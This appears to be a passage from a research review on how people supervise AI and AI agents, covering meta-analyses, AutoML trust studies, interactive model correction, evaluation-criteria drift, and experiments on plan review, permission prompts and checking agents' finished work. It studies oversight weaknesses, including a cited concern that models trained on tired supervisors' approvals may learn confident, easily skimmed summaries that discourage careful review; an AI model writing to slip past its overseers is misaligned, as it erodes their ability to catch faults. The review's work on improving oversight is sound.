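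If a person working with an AI performs worse than the AI alone, that also isn't always a reason to remove the person. Vaccaro and colleagues note that full automation may be illegal, unethical or unsafe, and in such cases the useful comparison is with people working unaided. The experiments also measured average performance. A company might accept slightly lower accuracy from a reviewer who prevents one disastrous release, but a study that scores every case equally would miss that benefit.

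### Newer evidence and the role of feedback

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis limited to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It includes 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced that loss to 0.20. The uncertainty ranges of the old and new estimates overlap, so the results don't show that combining people with AI has become less effective.

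The comparison with AI alone comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, and those 54 may not be typical of the rest. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the AI systems in it are probably well behind current ones. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

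In the new analysis, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. AI also outperformed people on decisions, while the two were about equal on creation. The poor results for decisions may therefore partly reflect how often the AI was better than people at the task. Neither finding establishes a cause, because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

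Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful explanation for the disappointing averages. They re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants rarely had a chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants whether their answers were right.

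When participants received feedback, human-AI combinations outperformed the better of the human or AI alone by 0.12 on average, and without feedback they did worse by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers: combinations gained 0.30 with feedback and lost 0.31 without it. An explanation may persuade people whether or not the AI is right, and feedback lets them learn which explanations to believe. However, the gain of 0.30 is based on 24 comparisons, and no study varied feedback while keeping everything else the same.

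If Berger and colleagues are right, supervising pipelines is hard to learn. Someone who approves a model that predicts cancellations waits a quarter to find out whether it was sound, and may have approved several more by then. They also learn little about any single decision from the result, since the model could have failed because of data leakage, a competitor or a badly chosen metric. A company could shorten the wait by having analysts review old models whose faults it already knows, then telling them what they missed.

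### Adjusting the output and deciding first

Two well-known experiments varied what people could do with an algorithm's answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) addressed people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. Participants forecast students' test scores and earned money for accuracy. They could use either their own forecasts or a statistical model's.

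Participants chose the model much more often if they could modify its forecasts, and their own forecasts were more accurate as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference, which suggests that having some control mattered more to people than how much they had. People who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process and more willing to use the algorithm again.

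Letting people make small adjustments to predictions helps when a good algorithm is going unused, but it could also make people accept a bad one. Suppose a manager may raise or lower each customer's predicted risk of cancelling by up to five percentage points. The manager may feel more comfortable with the model, but changes that small can't correct a model that predicts almost nobody will leave. Because small adjustments can increase trust and reliance while adding very little control, a designer who offers them also has to provide a way to reject the whole model.

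*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to keep people from accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. In the experiment, 199 people chose lower-carbohydrate replacements for ingredients in meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others used a "cognitive forcing" design, which encourages people to think before they accept an answer. They had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask for it.

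The forcing designs reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted. But people rated the most effective designs lowest, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A company's staff might therefore look for ways around the most effective safeguard, or the safeguard might give the least help to the reviewers who most need it.

Deciding first also takes time, and the earlier cost model can be used to estimate how much time is worth spending. In the cancellation example, one model in ten has a leak and finding it early saves $49,500, so each percentage point added to the early check's detection rate is worth about $50. If it costs an extra $100 for the analyst to write down the suspicious columns before seeing the software's list, doing so pays if it raises the detection rate by just over two points, say from 40% to 43%. Deciding first is practical for a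 list of columns but not for thousands of candidate models, which no analyst could judge unaided.

### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to language-model agents and go further, claiming that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. Agents produce more plans, actions and explanations than a person can follow, and people who face repeated approval prompts stop reading them closely. Supervisors also get less practice at the underlying work. People learning a new field with an agent's help may never acquire the skills to check its work.

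Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's reactions, and tired supervisors tend to approve whatever sounds fluent. If developers count those approvals as successes, later models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review even less likely.

The experiments most strongly support the claims about attention and reliance. People who passively received an expert system's answers were slower to decide when it failed, and participants in many studies accepted wrong advice. But the evidence that performance worsens after a breakdown comes largely from students, and the nuclear crews did not show this effect.

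Evidence for lasting loss of skill is much weaker. A study with one session of about 30 cases cannot detect a decline over months, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates do not cover learning or skill retention. The gain of 0.53 over unaided people was measured while people had AI, so it does not show how well they would do if it were taken away. Mitchell and colleagues cite other evidence, including developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with language models. Neither measures whether someone has become worse at finding faults. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk, not something they have observed.

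They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that judging a search result is far easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. However, the work on feedback gives the objection some support. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had useful information about its reliability. Adaptation may depend on whether supervisors find out about their mistakes.

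A direct test would assign some analysts to supervise agents for several months and others to keep building models by hand, then ask both groups to find planted faults without help. Testing them again after a rest would separate fatigue from loss of skill. The distinction matters because breaks and shorter shifts can restore attention but not forgotten knowledge. To maintain skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift.

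Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge warned against the similar practice of artificially increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. A company could reduce that risk by planting the errors in practice copies of the output and revealing them soon after each review. An analyst who approved a practice table containing Churn Reason would learn about the mistake the same day.

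## Laboratory experiments with model-building tools

Some experiments have asked people to build or correct a machine learning model, a task closer to an analyst's work than navigation or process control is. Each experiment let people control one or two stages of the pipeline and held the rest constant, so the results apply mainly to those stages.

### Model search with AutoML

Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021), in *AutoDS*, asked 30 professional data scientists at a technology company to predict heart disease from the records of 303 patients. Half, chosen at random, used AutoDS, an AutoML tool that prepares the data, builds features, and trains and ranks up to eight models. The other half wrote their own code in a notebook, a document for writing and running code piece by piece. The notebook came with outline code and five suggested algorithms. Everyone had up to 30 minutes and the data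 was already loaded, so the experiment mainly covered searching for models and choosing a final one.

| | AutoDS | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first results | 4.3 minutes for up to eight models | 15 minutes for one model |
| Submissions with a mistake | 0 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Average AUROC of the final model | 0.919 | 0.899 (the eight without mistakes) |
| Confidence in deploying the model, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

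The difference in mistakes is the clearest result, since a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Two notebook users never set aside data for testing, so they scored their models on the same data they had used for training. This error is easy to miss because it makes the score look better. Others reported a different metric from the one specified in the instructions, which is a less serious mistake and indicates little about the model itself.

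The advantage in model quality is less certain because the comparison leaves out almost half of the notebook group and the dataset is small. A test set made up of a fifth of the patients would have about 60 people, too few to be confident that a gap of 0.02 would hold for new patients.

AutoDS users had better models but less confidence in them. Wang and colleagues suggest that notebook users felt more confident because they had put more effort into their models. Some of that confidence was misplaced, since the notebook average includes the seven people who made mistakes. But the AutoDS users' low confidence may have been reasonable, because participants were asked about deploying a medical model built in half an hour. Almost all the notebook users said that with more time they would have explored the data further and consulted domain experts.

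Although AutoDS users had lower confidence in the model, their trust in AutoML rose from 2.7 out of 5 before the task to 3.5 afterwards, and all 15 wanted to use AutoDS in their daily work. People can reasonably think a tool is good and still want to check a particular model before releasing it.

Participants did not improve the automated results much. Seven of the 15 AutoDS users submitted a model that scored lower than the best one available, sometimes because they had already spent time on it. Of the seven people who edited the code AutoDS generated, two raised the score, two submitted slightly worse models, and three abandoned their changes. Wang and colleagues also found that people who examined more of the candidate models ended up with better ones, but their analysis used 11 factors to explain the results of 15 people, which is far too many to separate the effect of each.

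### Information that raises trust in AutoML

*Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies of what people want to know before they trust a model built by software. In the first, four graduate students spent 30 minutes with each of four commercial tools, which automated everything from data preparation to evaluation. Each preferred a different tool, but all said they did not understand some of what the tools were doing.

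In the second study, people had control only over approval. Twenty students looked at screenshots from IBM's AutoAI, which had produced four models for deciding on loan applications. Every student saw a basic version and a version with one addition. Half of them got charts showing how the values in each column were distributed, and the other half got a diagram of how the tool built its features.

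Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 with the basic version and 4.1 with an addition. Only three of the 20 students would have deployed any of the models after seeing the basic version, but 16 would have after seeing the fuller version. The two additions had similar effects.

The models were apparently the same in both versions, so the students became far more willing to approve them even though the models were no better. That would be useful if the models were sound and the students had been too cautious. But Drozdal and colleagues did not include a faulty model, so their results can't show whether the extra information helps people reject one. A clear diagram might make people just as willing to approve a cancellation model that uses Churn Reason.

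In the third study, the same students ranked 27 pieces of information by their importance for trust. Performance metrics came first, followed by graphs of performance, how the tool had prepared the raw data, and the meaning of each column, the last of which could help someone find the Churn Reason leak. How the tool split the data for testing came 24th, although a performance metric means little without that split, as the two notebook users who skipped it showed.

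Knowing how the tool built its features ranked 25th, yet a diagram of this process had raised trust about as much as the charts of the data. What people say they need may therefore be a poor predictor of what persuades them, and neither the ranking nor the trust result shows what would help them find a fault. The participants were students, and most probably had less experience than the people who approve models at a bank.

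AutoDS and the tools in these three studies predate agents that write their own code. AutoDS followed a fixed sequence of steps, which is probably why nobody using it forgot to set aside test data. Agents don't have to follow a fixed sequence, so people who use them may make mistakes that the AutoDS group did not.

### Correcting labels, features and goals

Interactive machine learning gives people control over other stages. Amershi and colleagues describe several tools that researchers tested with users.

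| Tool | What people controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crayons (2003) | Labels: they painted parts of an image as foreground or background | People with no machine learning background quickly found and corrected errors |
| CueFlik (2008) | Labels: they chose example images of a concept | They trained better models when they saw only the best and worst matches than when they saw every image |
| EnsembleMatrix (2009) | Model search: they decided how much weight each of several models should have in a combined prediction | Within an hour, they matched the best published combinations for the same data |
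| ManiMatrix (2010) | The goal: they chose which kinds of error to reduce | Novices quickly adjusted the model as they wished |
| A text classifier that answered "why" questions (2011) | Features: they changed how strongly words counted towards each topic | Most people made the classifier more accurate, but all of them had difficulties |

These results aren't enough to rank the stages, because each experiment used a different task and most compared versions of a single tool. They do show that people with little training can contribute at several stages if they can see the effects of what they do. ManiMatrix is relevant to the cancellation model because a manager may not know how to set a decision threshold but may know that missing a customer who is about to leave costs more than making an unnecessary offer.

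Small design changes affected how well people did the same job. In 2010, Amershi and others added a history to CueFlik so that people could compare earlier models and undo their changes. With the history, people trained better models in the same amount of time, even though they performed more actions. One participant said that working without it "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

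The robot whose constant questions had annoyed the people teaching it learned just as fast when it asked only after they invited questions, and people preferred this. In separate studies, Rosenthal and Dey found that people labelled examples most accurately when they saw enough context and the model's prediction, but not its uncertainty. However, people who see the prediction first may accept it even when it is wrong, as participants did in the experiment on low-carbon ingredients.

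A label gives the correct answer without the reason for it. If someone moves an email to another folder, the move doesn't show whether the reason was the topic or the sender, and an email classifier may need many more examples to learn which. EluciDebug, which Kulesza and colleagues tested in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (2015), explains each prediction and lets the user correct the explanation, so the user can change the features behind a prediction as well as its label.

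EluciDebug users understood the classifier 52% better than people using a traditional system and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. Because twice is the maximum, the typical gain in efficiency was probably smaller. EluciDebug combined explanations with a new way to make corrections, and this comparison does not show how much each contributed. With an explanation alone, someone might recognise a bad feature but be unable to remove it.

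### When a local correction harms the model

Correcting a feature affects every case that has it, which makes the correction both powerful and risky. In the 2011 experiment with "why" questions, people struggled to choose which of thousands of words to adjust. After they changed one, they had trouble understanding why predictions changed for documents that seemed unrelated.

In an invented example of how this happens, the phone company's complaint classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a complaint. If the total is above zero, it labels the complaint as a threat to leave. The naive Bayes classifier in the 2011 experiment can work this way, although it also takes into account how common each answer is. An employee notices that complaint A is misclassified, blames the word "contract", and sets its weight to zero.

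| Complaint | Correct answer | Weights | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No threat | contract +1.2, thanks −0.9 | +0.3 (wrong) | −0.9 (right) |
| B | Threat | contract +1.2, expires +0.4, slow −1.0 | +0.6 (right) | −0.6 (wrong) |
| C | Threat | contract +1.2, refund −0.5 | +0.7 (right) | −0.5 (wrong) |

The edit corrects the prediction for the complaint the employee was looking at but makes the predictions for two others wrong. If the tool shows only that complaint, the edit looks like a success, and the employee may make more like it. A better tool would apply the edit to a set of labelled complaints, show how many predictions it corrected and how many it made wrong, and let the employee undo it. The company would also need to set aside other complaints for a final test, because an employee who keeps editing until the results on one set look good may be fitting the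 classifier to that set.

An analyst can't always judge an edit by test results, though. Deleting Churn Reason is right, but it would make the cancellation model look much worse on test data that contains the same leak. A tool that rejected every edit that lowered the score would restore the column. The analyst therefore needs test data that matches real use, or enough knowledge of the records to overrule the score.

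### How correcting a model affects trust in it

Correcting a model might also change how people feel about it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested this with 153 online workers and what appeared to be face-detection software, whose outputs the researchers had prepared by hand. Participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images, 18 of which contained errors.

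One group corrected the errors by deleting or drawing boxes around faces, and the researchers told them the software would learn from these corrections. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong. Within each group, the software's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%.

People who made corrections thought the software was less accurate and trusted it less, whether or not it had improved. The differences were fairly small, and making corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the errors better because they had spent time fixing them.

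However, the people who made corrections, unlike the others, also believed that the software was learning from them. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two factors by adding a group that made corrections without expecting the software to learn and a group that expected it to learn but made no corrections. With 107 participants and accuracy fixed at 80%, neither factor had a significant effect on trust. But people who made corrections saw the software as having changed more for the worse than people who made none.

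The researchers still conclude that this kind of correction lowers trust, but the new experiment provides little support for this. It was smaller than the first and reused some of its data, so it isn't an independent replication. The effect may be real but small.

Two further experiments used a text classifier that decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks. Some of the 238 participants only reviewed its predictions, some corrected them, and some also changed the list of the five words that mattered most to each prediction. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. All the groups thought the classifier was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Participants in the face experiment, by contrast, had thought the software was getting worse.

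Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of feedback. A face is either in a box or not, so correcting the box means fixing an obvious mistake. People can disagree more about which words matter, so changing them may feel like teaching the classifier to reason as the user does. This is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways. For example, only the text classifier gave reasons for its predictions.

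Differences between the 2020 experiment and the forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and others may explain their seemingly conflicting results. In the 2020 experiment, which used faces, participants had to correct every error they saw, and their trust in the model fell. In the forecasting experiment, people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but they could choose whether to adjust them and had a stake in the result. Dietvorst and others also measured whether people chose to use the model, while Honeycutt and colleagues measured what people thought of it. Being able to change a model may make people more willing to use it, even if having to fix its mistakes lowers their opinion of it.

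The researchers also warn that offering control can backfire. They cite earlier research in which people who felt a system had ignored their feedback became more frustrated than if they had never been able to give any. An analyst who keeps deleting a column that an automated pipeline keeps restoring might well react the same way. The four experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues could not test this directly, because the software never used anyone's feedback.

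### Criteria that change during evaluation

At the evaluation stage, people decide what counts as a good result. This is fairly simple for the cancellation model, because each customer either leaves or stays. It is harder for a language model that writes summaries or product descriptions, since many outputs can be acceptable. Developers therefore write criteria and use code or another language model to check thousands of outputs against them.

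Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied how people set these criteria with a tool called EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and generates several possible checks for each one. The user then grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades. Nine practitioners used it to evaluate a language model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets.

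The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to work out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe two forms. Some people added a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of mistake, and others changed what an existing criterion meant. For example, two people first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were.

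Even when a criterion stayed the same, participants could interpret it differently. Everyone wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but one participant meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to report "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked only for the symbol. This check matched the second participant's grades but not the first's, and more grading could not have fixed this because all the candidate checks had the same fault.

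A separate test suggests that people can usefully intervene by choosing the criteria. The researchers chose criteria for two sets of outputs and compared the resulting checks with those from a fully automatic system. For product descriptions, four checks based on the chosen criteria caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine automatic checks caught 49%. For summaries of medical calls, both methods caught 33%, using three checks based on the chosen criteria and five automatic checks.

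Neither method was good enough to use without further review. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good product descriptions, and both missed two-thirds of the bad medical summaries. The researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves, so other people might get worse results.

Changing the criteria doesn't always improve the evaluation. Adding a criterion for a newly discovered mistake makes the evaluation more complete. Relaxing one because the model often breaks it may correct an unreasonable demand or lower the standard to suit the model. The study can't distinguish these cases because it had no independent measure of which criteria were right. It was also short, and the criteria might have stopped changing if people had graded for longer. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the criteria depended on the outputs people saw and new outputs keep arriving.

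Later work found similar changes over longer periods. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an observational study of a chatbot project, domain experts compared their assessments with an AI judge's scores. When the two disagreed, the experts tried to clarify the wording of the criteria, adjust the scales and add guidance. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) adds that discovering criteria from examples is not enough for a scoring system, because the resulting rules must work together and cover every input, including unusual ones.

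People can also be inconsistent when their criteria stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart, and repeated one idea without telling them. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately (0.59, where 1 is perfect). A change in one person's rating had to reach about 4.4 points before it could be confidently distinguished from ordinary inconsistency. The importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility changed little.

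Zhang and colleagues also adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they allowed for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. This is a reason not to treat one set of human ratings as a fixed standard. However, the repeated idea's average rating rose by only 0.44 points, which is not clearly different from zero, so the correction may have been partly noise.

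A company could handle changing criteria by having people grade a first sample, revise the criteria, and then apply the final version to outputs nobody has seen. Showing graders a few outputs again without telling them would show how consistent they are. Some requirements can be set before any training. For example, the phone company can require the cancellation model to use only what was known on the prediction date, and no output from the model would justify relaxing that rule.

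## Laboratory experiments on supervising AI agents

An agent can plan an analysis, write the code, fix its own crashes and deliver a finished model without human involvement. The people responsible for the model have to decide when to check the agent's work. They can read the plan before the run, watch while the agent works, approve each action, or check the result at the end. Researchers have tested people at all four points, mostly with planted faults or tasks they knew the agent got wrong, so they could count the errors people missed.

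### Reviewing the plan

If people correct a mistake in an agent's plan before the agent acts, they have no actions to undo. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested how well people correct plans, using 248 online workers and an agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. It wrote a numbered plan and then turned each step into one action.

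Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action before it ran, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. The table gives the share of participants who got the right result.

| Task | Could do neither | Could check actions | Could edit the plan | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
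| Alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan, badly carried out) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but each step became a single action, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody who was unable to edit the plan got the right result, and only 12% of those who could edit it got the right result. The alarm plan had no errors, and editing it did harm, with a success rate of 92% among people who could not edit the plan and 79% among those who could.

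The plan for the trip was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so reviewing the plan could not have prevented the mistake. People who checked the agent's actions succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 5% for those who didn't. Most people who had the chance to stop the wrong itinerary still failed to do so.

Most participants trusted plans that seemed plausible. Among people who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, because the researchers counted any plan that received less than their top mark as one that people should distrust. One such plan, for paying a credit card bill, led to the right result 78% of the time with no human help. But the currency plan failed every time, and at least 80% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

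The participants were handling someone else's errands for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, so they may have read less carefully than an analyst would. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to an analyst's work. Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python answered questions about datasets with help from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers had altered the data so that the model got every question wrong unless someone intervened. When asked for the five most highly rated Nivea products, for example, it left out Nivea's sub-brands and did not clean the ratings column.

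Each participant used three interfaces. One listed the model's assumptions about each column, followed by its whole plan, and let people edit both before any code ran. Another let them edit assumptions and actions one step at a time. The third was an ordinary chat in which people could only ask for changes.

People felt more in control with the two editable interfaces and found the model's work easier to check and fix. Participants' results differed much less between interfaces. In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while at least one mistake remained, even though the researchers had told them that finding mistakes was their job. This happened 13 times with the chat, 10 times with the whole plan and 8 times with the step-by-step version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how much control people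 felt, and that actual control still needs measuring.

The interface did help when it showed a column's values beside the model's assumptions about them. This let one participant quickly notice that some Korean dramas had the genre "Unknown".

Some people also avoided correcting early steps because an early edit made the software regenerate everything after it, which erased any later edits. An analyst who has spent an hour adjusting a cancellation model might hesitate to delete a leaking column for the same reason.

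### Watching the agent work

Agents' mistakes in data work rarely stop a run. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had people build prediction models with an agent. The agent produced few crashes or syntax errors, even with the weaker of the two Claude models used, but it made many silent errors, including questionable assumptions and unsuitable data processing.

In their example, an agent preparing a sales forecast calculates rolling averages of past sales. These averages are missing at the start of each product's history, where there are no earlier sales to average. The agent then deletes every row with a missing value. This removes the early records, but the code still runs and the table looks clean.

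Chen and colleagues gave 15 people two of six modelling tasks each, such as predicting which phone customers would cancel, with 30 minutes per task. Five saw the agent's raw logs. Another five saw layered summaries of its activity, based on an earlier system called DiLLS, with automatic warnings about suspicious steps. The last five used MUSE, which had similar warnings but organised its summaries by stage of data work. It also let people question, verify or revise a step on the spot.

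People succeeded on 5 of 10 tasks with raw logs and on 9 of 10 with each of the two structured displays. The researchers counted any mistake in preparing the data, building features, or choosing, training and evaluating the model as a failure. But all seven failed tasks took the full 30 minutes, so the displays may have helped people finish in time more than they helped them find errors. Two people accounted for four of the five failures with raw logs. Even if the tasks were independent, a gap this large in favour of a structured display would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

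How people responded to warnings is more informative. The software raised 39 warnings in the DiLLS group and 36 in the MUSE group. People fixed an average of 2.8 with MUSE and 0.8 with DiLLS, where they had to find the relevant code and change it in a separate editor. If these are averages per person, MUSE users fixed about 14 of their 36 warnings and DiLLS users about 4 of their 39.

Both groups still succeeded on nine out of ten tasks, so most of the warnings they ignored can't have pointed to anything the researchers counted as a mistake. Making repairs easier led to more repairs, but the experiment doesn't show that it improved the models.

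People also chose which warnings to act on. Warnings about method, such as evaluating a model on a single split of the data, led to seven requests for revision. Warnings that required judgement about what the data meant led to two revisions and one question. Yet the most common warnings, at 56%, were about unverified assumptions on how the data were structured.

A user can agree to test on several splits without knowing anything about the business, but a warning about Churn Reason would be harder to act on without knowledge of the company's records.

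Chen and colleagues report that people were most confident in their results with MUSE, but they don't say which interface each of the three averages (4.20, 2.60 and 5.80 out of 7) belongs to. The claim holds only if 5.80 is the average for MUSE. If the figures follow the order in which the paper introduces the interfaces, people with raw logs averaged 4.20 and people with DiLLS 2.60. The raw-log group would then have been more confident than the DiLLS group, even though it failed half its tasks and the DiLLS group succeeded on nine in ten. This is possible, since DiLLS users saw warnings that they found hard to act on, but the figures may also contain an error.

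People need time as well as a readable display to watch an agent, and their attention tends to drift. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what people do while an agent works. The waits typically lasted just over a minute. They built a side panel called Sidecar that lists choices the agent has made without instructions from the user and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen employees of a technology company made short videos or small web applications, once with the panel and once without.

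With the Sidecar panel, people spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. Six people noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them saw what kind of game the agent was building in time to change it. In the session without the panel, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared.

This attention took mental effort, and the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. One participant, a designer, saw no use in suggestions about an algorithm, because she had deliberately left such matters to the agent. Pu and colleagues did not count errors, so their results show that people stayed more involved but not that they caught more faults. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, so that interest may fade.

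### Approving each action

Coding agents often ask a person for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people read these requests in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

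Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). An automated check blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The check is a classifier that looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. Older experiments on vigilance would predict such a decline. Under the cost rule for reviews, if the risk and the possible loss stay the same, the later reviews were worth less than a third as much as the early ones but took just as much of the person's time.

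Tiredness can't be the main explanation, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Shorter sessions or more breaks might bring the detection rate back to about 17%, which would still be poor.

The published counts also show that people added little to the software check. Testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the check let through, compared with 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked. The commands that the software missed were therefore harder for people to recognise too. Adding human review of every command would have raised the total caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

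The testers had little reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment and had no projects of their own to protect. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Each tester also encountered only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether some people are consistently better at catching them, or whether a near miss makes someone more alert.

Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking through faster.

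The company also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the check lets its agent run for longer without interruption. The most important missing figure is how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100% but been useless.

The low score for people is more credible than the size of the software's advantage. However, people may score that low only on small, repetitive decisions. In real use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans.

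For a company running a machine learning pipeline, the experiment is more useful for protecting files than for avoiding a bad model. A command that deletes the customer database looks dangerous, but one that trains a model on Churn Reason looks like any other training command, so a check for destructive actions would not block it. Letting software handle routine permissions could give people more time to examine the data, but they would still have to find the leak themselves.

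### Checking finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find silent errors once an agent has finished. Thirty-six people, most with intermediate Python skills, used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a fault that the tests didn't cover. The instructions explained that code could pass the tests without meeting every requirement.

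Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. When they missed a fault, they usually didn't suspect it. In 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed fault, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had found the fault.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
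| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without a targeted check, one of them just by reading the code.

Few people skipped checking altogether. The largest drop is between the first two rows, because many people only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not necessarily expose this fault, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence that exposed the fault but didn't recognise what it meant.

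People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they found the fault (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

Skill in Python helped participants fix silent faults, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. This fits Bainbridge's argument that a supervisor needs the skills of the job, and it suggests that practice in delegating to agents does not replace those skills.

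Participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the last three. They fixed 28% of the silent faults before this feedback and 51% after it, mainly because they had become better at recognising faults. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement is consistent with Berger and colleagues' finding that feedback is linked to better results. However, everyone received the feedback and had also had more practice by then, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice.

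A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the faulty task came immediately after one whose tests had failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, people did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, though, the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose would be better for measuring people's attention than for sustaining it.

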